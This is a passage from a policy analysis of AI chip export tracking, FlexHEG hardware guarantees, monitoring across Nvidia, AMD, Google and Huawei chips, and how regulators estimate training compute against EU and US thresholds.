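Huizenga's text covers data-centre chips in the export classes built around 3A090, plus "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It therefore covers AMD's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and it doesn't mention CUDA. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and could demand the information it needs to do so from anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chips. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or hardware changes for location checks, or to regulate chips inside the United States.

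This would not need a large new bureaucracy. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that under the committee's version BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the deadlines are too long and objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspections can come at short notice.

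By July, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, and the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), which gave congressional leaders the last approval they needed to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law soon, though its final wording may differ from the June text.

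### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A chip's location doesn't reveal what the chip is doing. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, are a proposal for chips that could prove to an outsider what they are doing without revealing the owner's model or data. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a much simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, which would check the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip.

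The guarantee processor could then sign a statement that, for example, a training run had stayed below an agreed number of operations or had used only certain data. It could also enforce rules, such as a ban on running without a valid licence. The guarantees are flexible because the parties to an agreement could update the rules without replacing the chips.

FlexHEG would not depend on CUDA, but each maker's chips have their own instructions, so the guarantee processor would probably need different software for each. Ansari says FlexHEG requires research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow a chip down. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say strong physical security could take several years.

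In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries could come to trust a chip-monitoring system. Adopting one company's existing security features would be difficult, because these are often so closely tied to the company's other technology that governments couldn't easily make competitors copy them. Companies also design these features to counter commercial threats, and do so in a hurry to release the next chip. Aarne and Petrie prefer an open design that experts from every side can inspect, and mention two open-source security projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points.

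If two groups of countries couldn't agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every chip would contain both and would lock itself if their outputs differed. This would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think raising the overhead from, say, 5 per cent of a chip's cost to 10 per cent would be tolerable.

An international body would also have to oversee production. Its inspectors might take one finished device in every 1,000 for detailed tests. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. The body would keep a register of factories, data centres and powerful chips that lack a guarantee processor, including those made before the system began. Aarne and Petrie think it could probably leave out consumer GPUs.

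### Three programs that leave Nvidia's chips

Software that moves AI programs between chips lets a developer move a program to a chip that has no monitoring mechanism. And as developers spread their work over several makers' chips, a regulator has to get a working mechanism from each maker. How much either problem matters depends on where the chips are and who runs them, as three cases show.

The government loses almost no ability to monitor a start-up that converts its CUDA code with HIPIFY and rents MI300Xs instead of H100s from an American cloud company. Fleet Intelligence can't report on the new chips, but Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so it didn't cover the old chips either. The cloud company still knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long, and the building's electricity use is still metered.

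It would lose more if the same chips were in Malaysia. Nvidia would require a neocloud to track the H100s, but its requirement wouldn't apply to AMD's MI300Xs. The Chip Security Act would close this gap because it would also apply to AMD's exports.

When a PyTorch model runs on Google's TPUs, a regulator can get most of what it needs from one company. Google designs the chips, writes their compiler and owns most of the data centres that use them. It reportedly also tracks the location of its TPUs to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. For TPUs abroad, Google could probably meet the Chip Security Act's requirements without landmark servers, by regularly stating that it still controls all of them. But the regulator would have no separate chip maker or cloud provider whose records it could compare with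 Google's.

When the same model runs on Ascend chips in China, the American government loses nearly every way of monitoring it except observation from outside. Huawei has no reason to give it location data, a Chinese cloud company won't share its customer records, and American inspectors can't enter the building. Satellite images can still show a large data centre and its heat, and analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes, as Epoch AI does, but neither method shows who is using the chips or for what.

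The Chinese government could use any of the four kinds of monitoring itself. If it signed an agreement with the United States, inspections would be possible immediately and FlexHEG perhaps later. Without an agreement, better software for Huawei's Ascend chips reduces what the American government can find out, because a Chinese developer can move work from rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where Nvidia will require tracking, to Ascend chips in China. Huawei's small output limits how much work can move.

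### Is one dominant vendor easier to monitor?

With one dominant vendor, a regulator has to persuade only one company, which can then pressure its customers. Nvidia already pressures its customers without a law requiring it to. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating any chips, according to Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. It has also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must reportedly join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

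Cloud companies accept such conditions because they need Nvidia's chips and can't get enough of them. If their customers' programs ran equally well on AMD's chips, a company that didn't want to hand over its customer list could order from AMD. Each maker might then hesitate to impose strict conditions for fear of losing sales. Software lock-in therefore does help this kind of voluntary monitoring, and translation makes such monitoring weaker.

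But a government that depends on one company's cooperation gets only as much monitoring as that company finds convenient. Nvidia had a tool that could indicate a chip's country for almost a year before it announced that any neocloud would have to use it. It made the announcement three days before Huang had to testify to the Senate. Meanwhile, Nvidia's trade association was opposing a legal requirement.

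Nvidia also has a smaller share of the market than it once did. If Google kept shipping TPUs at its third-quarter 2026 rate, it would ship the equivalent of 8 million H100s in a year, about a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Most of this growth doesn't depend on translated CUDA code, because Google has always had its own software.

People who worry less about several vendors can point out that other parts of the industry are still concentrated. TSMC knows how many processors Nvidia, AMD and Google have each ordered, and the few makers of high-bandwidth memory can provide a second count. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and know who uses it. Together, these companies could supply much of the information for a register of every vendor's chips.

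This reply is convincing only for chips in large American clouds. TSMC doesn't know where a chip goes after the designer sells it, and the big cloud companies don't know about chips in a small data centre in Malaysia. The designer's own tracking is most useful for chips like those, so a regulator would still need it from AMD and anyone else who exports advanced chips.

### Getting several chip makers to cooperate

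Congress can require AMD, Google and Amazon to cooperate because they are American companies. The difficulty is mainly technical. Nvidia's H100 has security hardware on the AI chip itself, which can sign a message to a landmark server. AMD's best-known equivalent, SEV-SNP, mainly protects programs on the ordinary processor beside the AI chip, so the same procedure may not work for both vendors.

A regulator could avoid much of this by specifying the result and leaving the method to each company. It might require a signed answer in a standard format and let AMD and Nvidia decide how their chips produce it. All chipmakers could share the same landmark servers, so each additional one would mostly add the work of writing and checking its own software. The Chip Security Act allows this because Commerce can accept different mechanisms from different companies. But officials would then have to judge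 whether an audit of one company's chips was as reliable as a location check on another's.

Huawei is different because the American government can't require it to do anything in China. Better software for its Ascend chips could even reduce the monitoring of American ones. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to compare foreign chips with American ones every year and allows it to waive the tracking requirements. To waive them, Commerce would have to find that tracking placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and show that its other export powers hadn't dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules.

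Huawei makes too few chips today to export them in large numbers. If that changed, good translation software would make its chips easier for foreign customers to adopt, and American chip makers would have a stronger case for a waiver.

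## Compute accounting across different chips

Knowing where chips are doesn't tell a government how much computing they amount to. Compute accounting deals with three quantities:

- the operations that a developer used to train a model
- the chips that a company or country holds
- the work that those chips could do with the available software

Suppose a developer moves its training program from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Training the same model still takes the same number of operations, but Huawei's chips can now do more useful work because they can run a program they couldn't run before. An estimate of what a country's chips can do may therefore go out of date even if nobody makes or buys a chip.

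### The legal thresholds

The EU, California and New York set thresholds for the number of operations used to train an AI model. The EU's is 10²⁵. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more operations than that must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

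Many experts consider this threshold too low. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Union's *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026), but it appears to have left the threshold unchanged.

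California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

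None of these thresholds depends on who made the chips, but differences in their wording could matter for some chips. The EU's threshold is in floating-point operations, while California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations". The Ascend 910C can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Huawei converted DeepSeek's R1 model to 8-bit integers to run it on that chip. If a developer generated training data this way, California would count the operations. A literal reading of the EU's law would leave them out, though its drafters probably didn't intend this.

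### Two ways to estimate a training run

In its guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission (2025) lets them estimate training operations by any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. It describes two common ones. A company can calculate from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights (parameters) × number of training tokens

Or it can calculate from the hardware:

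operations = number of chips × time × peak performance per chip × utilisation

The Commission estimates that training a language model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. For another model, it multiplies 370,000 H100 hours by the chip's peak performance and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

The model-based formula is for models that use all their weights for every token. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the company should count only those. By this count, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is almost exactly at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all 1.6 trillion of its weights would give 3.4 × 10²⁶, more than three times California's threshold.

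Companies also have to decide which computation to count. The Commission includes the operations used to generate private training data, even data the developer then discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, the training of a separate model that the new one learns from, and *recomputation*, which means recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

Developers need more recomputation on chips with less memory. If they have to repeat the whole prediction step, the total rises by a third, from six operations per weight per token to eight. Meta could avoid some recomputation on AMD's MI350X because that chip has more memory than Nvidia's B200. The Commission leaves recomputation out, so its count is the same for both chips. A counter built into the chip would include recomputation, along with any redundant operations in a badly translated program, so a regulator would have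 to correct the reading for each chip and program.

### The same run on H100s and Ascends

Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁵ operations. One uses 10,000 Nvidia H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and the other uses 10,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30 per cent.

| | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 989 | 752 |
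| Actual utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Length of the run | 29 days | 51 days |
| Model-based count | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Hardware count, assuming 40% | 10²⁵ | 1.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware count, assuming 50% | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.67 × 10²⁵ |

The model-based count is the same for both. The hardware count is right for the Ascends only if the company uses their real utilisation. If it assumes 40 per cent, a typical figure for Nvidia's chips, it overstates the run's compute by a third.

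The Commission's 30 per cent margin would cover that error, because the true figure is 25 per cent below the reported one. But both of the Commission's worked examples of the hardware method use Nvidia chips and assume 50 per cent utilisation. A company that copied this assumption would stay within the margin for the H100 run, where the true figure is 20 per cent below the reported one, but not for the Ascend run, where it is 40 per cent below. The 50 per cent is only an illustration, since the guidelines ask for the utilisation a company achieved or expects, but it suits Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's.

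An outdated utilisation figure can instead lead a regulator to underestimate compute. Huawei raised utilisation on its Pangu Ultra MoE model from 18.9 to 30 per cent with better software. A regulator that still assumed 18.9 per cent would estimate the Ascend run at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and wrongly conclude it was below the EU's threshold.

The number format can also distort a hardware count. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so a developer that trains in 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold in half the time at the same utilisation. If the regulator mistakenly used the 16-bit peak for such a run, it would count only half the operations. American export rules use a measure called TPP, which gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

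The two methods are also not fully independent. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the model-based count by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. A developer that puts this utilisation into the hardware formula gets the model-based count back, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the count is correct.

A regulator can check the developer's declaration better with records of chip time from a third party, such as a cloud provider. At peak speed, the Ascend chips could have performed 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 51 days. If the developer declared 10²⁴ operations, that would imply only 3 per cent utilisation, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were doing.

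This check is too crude for runs close to the threshold. Utilisation between 19 and 40 per cent is plausible for Ascends, so estimates of the compute used range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Published figures for Nvidia's chips run from about 20 to 56 per cent, so estimates for the H100s range from 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. But a European regulator could rent some H100s and run a short sample of the training to measure their utilisation. This would be harder with Ascends, because the American government warns that using them anywhere may break its export rules.

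### Why H100-equivalents mislead across makers

Analysts usually add up a country's chips in H100-equivalents, which compare peak performance. These totals mislead when analysts assume that an H100-equivalent of one maker's chips does the same work as an H100-equivalent of another's. Using an Nvidia chip as the unit does not cause this problem. If analysts counted in Ascend 910Cs instead, every total would rise by 32 per cent and the ratios between countries would stay the same.

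How many H100s a chip is equivalent to depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic, it can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, nearly seven times the H100's top speed, which is in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that can use 4-bit numbers gets much more from a B300 than one that needs 16-bit precision.

Epoch AI compares most chips by their 8-bit floating-point speeds, but it compares the Ascend 910C with the H100 at 16 bits because the 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format. By that measure, a 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100. It would be worth only 0.38 for a program designed around 8-bit floating-point numbers, because it would have to use 16-bit arithmetic while the H100 ran at its full 8-bit speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about 330,000 of them from 910Cs, so halving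 the 910C's value would reduce Huawei's total by nearly a fifth.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, and each counts as about half an H100. But the 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second between memory and processor, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR and 3.3 for the H100. The 950DT is therefore far better than the 950PR at generating a model's answers.

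Epoch AI also totals chip production by memory speed, using the H100's memory speed as the unit. By that measure, the chips Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026 equal 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output, compared with about half a per cent by arithmetic speed. A government worried about large training runs should give more weight to arithmetic speed, and one worried about how many users China can serve should look at both.

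Connections between chips are harder still to summarise. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each have the same total as one site with 100,000, but the single site is much better suited to a large training run. Data sheets are also hard to compare, because some makers add up the traffic in both directions. Blablová and Rahman list 540 gigabytes per second for the 910C's links and 900 for the H100's, a ratio of 0.6. Epoch AI gives the 910C about 400 in one direction. The H100's one-way figure is 450, so the two chips' one-way link speeds are nearly equal.

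A link's speed also depends on where the other chip is. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Each chip in Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second, but not necessarily to a distant chip. A single number for each chip can't represent these differences.

Finally, the amount of work the same hardware can do depends heavily on its software. Epoch AI cites a test of Nvidia's GB300 rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with the serving program vLLM and 9,228 with SGLang, at about the same response speed for each user. The rack counted as the same number of H100-equivalents in both cases. This nearly fivefold difference occurred on Nvidia's own chips, so the problem isn't limited to chipmakers with poor software.

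### When software improves after the count

Software can make chips more productive years after an analyst has counted them. Suppose a country holds 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 76,000 H100-equivalents, and uses all of them for one training run of 10²⁶ operations:

| Utilisation | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 18.9% | 81 days |
| 30% | 51 days |
| 40% | 38 days |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 15 days |

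These times could matter for an international agreement. Suppose two governments limit their stocks of chips so that a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least 80 days, giving inspectors time to notice it. If they base the limit on a utilisation of 18.9 per cent, a software update that raises utilisation to 30 per cent would cut the warning time to 51 days, even though every chip remains at its registered location.

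The governments could guard against this by basing the limit on peak performance, which no software can exceed. But they would then have to hold about a fifth as many chips for the same warning time. A more practical limit might assume the highest utilisation that anyone has achieved on any maker's chips. This would treat Huawei's chips as if their software were already as good as Nvidia's. That assumption overstates what China can do today, but it is a sensible precaution in an agreement meant to last for years.

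A software improvement can also apply to chips already in data centres, such as the Ascends that Huawei made in 2025, whereas a new factory adds only to future production. Estimates of China's usable compute therefore need to specify the date of the software as well as the chips.

### Mixed fleets and mixed runs

Companies such as Meta now own chips from several makers. For a run that uses different kinds of chip, the Commission's hardware method takes an average peak performance, weighted by the number of each kind, and multiplies it by an average utilisation. This works only if the company gives faster chips more weight when it averages utilisation. It is safer to calculate the compute for each kind separately and add the results.

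Even then, a regulator can't look up a standard utilisation for each chip, because utilisation depends on how the developer divides the work. Suppose a developer trains one model on 10,000 H100s and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, and gives every chip the same amount of work. The H100s have to wait for the slower Ascends. If the Ascends run at 30 per cent utilisation, the H100s can reach at most 23 per cent, although they might reach 40 per cent on their own. A regulator that assumed 30 per cent for the Ascends and 40 per cent for the H100s would overstate the total operations by 38 per cent. The developer could reduce the waiting by giving the Ascends less work, which would change the H100s' utilisation again.

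A run can also move from one maker's chips to another's between stages. Suppose a developer uses Nvidia chips to train a model on 15 trillion tokens, with 100 billion weights used per token. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, so this stage takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then uses Huawei's Ascend chips to generate 6 trillion tokens of practice answers, which takes two operations per weight for each token and adds 1.2 × 10²⁴. Training on the best trillion of those tokens adds another 0.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a regulator with records from only the Nvidia chips would think the run was below it.

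DeepSeek may already have divided its training this way, because it reportedly used Ascends for some of V4's training, possibly only the later stages. The model-based method handles such a run easily because it requires the number of tokens at each stage, not the make of chip. The hardware method is likely to fail at the generation stage, when memory access often slows the chips and utilisation can be far lower than in ordinary training.

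### What a regulator would need to know

Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates, along with the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. For a run on several kinds of chip, a regulator would need somewhat more detail:

- the chips used at each stage, where they were and how long they ran
- the number format at each stage and the peak speed used in the estimate
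- the weights used per token and the number of tokens, including any that the developer generated and discarded
- how the developer measured utilisation, and with which version of the software

There is no standard way to produce these records. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no agreed method for measuring training compute across different model designs. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for technical standards for general-purpose models.

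Cloud providers have records that could reveal the size of a training run, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to them. If a company trains on its own chips, there may be no outside provider for regulators to ask. Regulators could instead look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check works for any maker's chips, but it can't distinguish a false declaration from a better algorithm.

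The model-based method is more practical before training begins, because a developer using an unfamiliar chip may not know how long the run will take but does know the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Timing matters because companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and Erben and colleagues think companies usually know this one to three weeks before the main training starts. An error near the threshold doesn't necessarily determine how a model is classified, because the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

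### Which methods assume Nvidia

The thresholds in operations and the model-based method work equally well for every maker's chips. So does the hardware method, if the developer measures utilisation on the chips it used. A register of chips can also be neutral between makers if it records each chip model separately, with its arithmetic speeds, memory and links, so that analysts can recalculate the total for different purposes.

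The hardware method depends on Nvidia's data when a regulator uses figures from Nvidia's chips in place of missing utilisation figures. Estimates of what a country could do with its chips have the same weakness, because analysts have far more measurements from Nvidia's hardware than from Huawei's. Applying Nvidia's figures to Huawei's chips currently tends to make them look more productive than they are. An analyst who corrects for this with an old figure for Huawei's Ascend chips may miss later improvements.

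A count of the world's computing power based on Nvidia's sales would miss Google's TPUs. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year, so leaving them out would distort the total far more than using the wrong utilisation rate for all of Huawei's Ascend chips.
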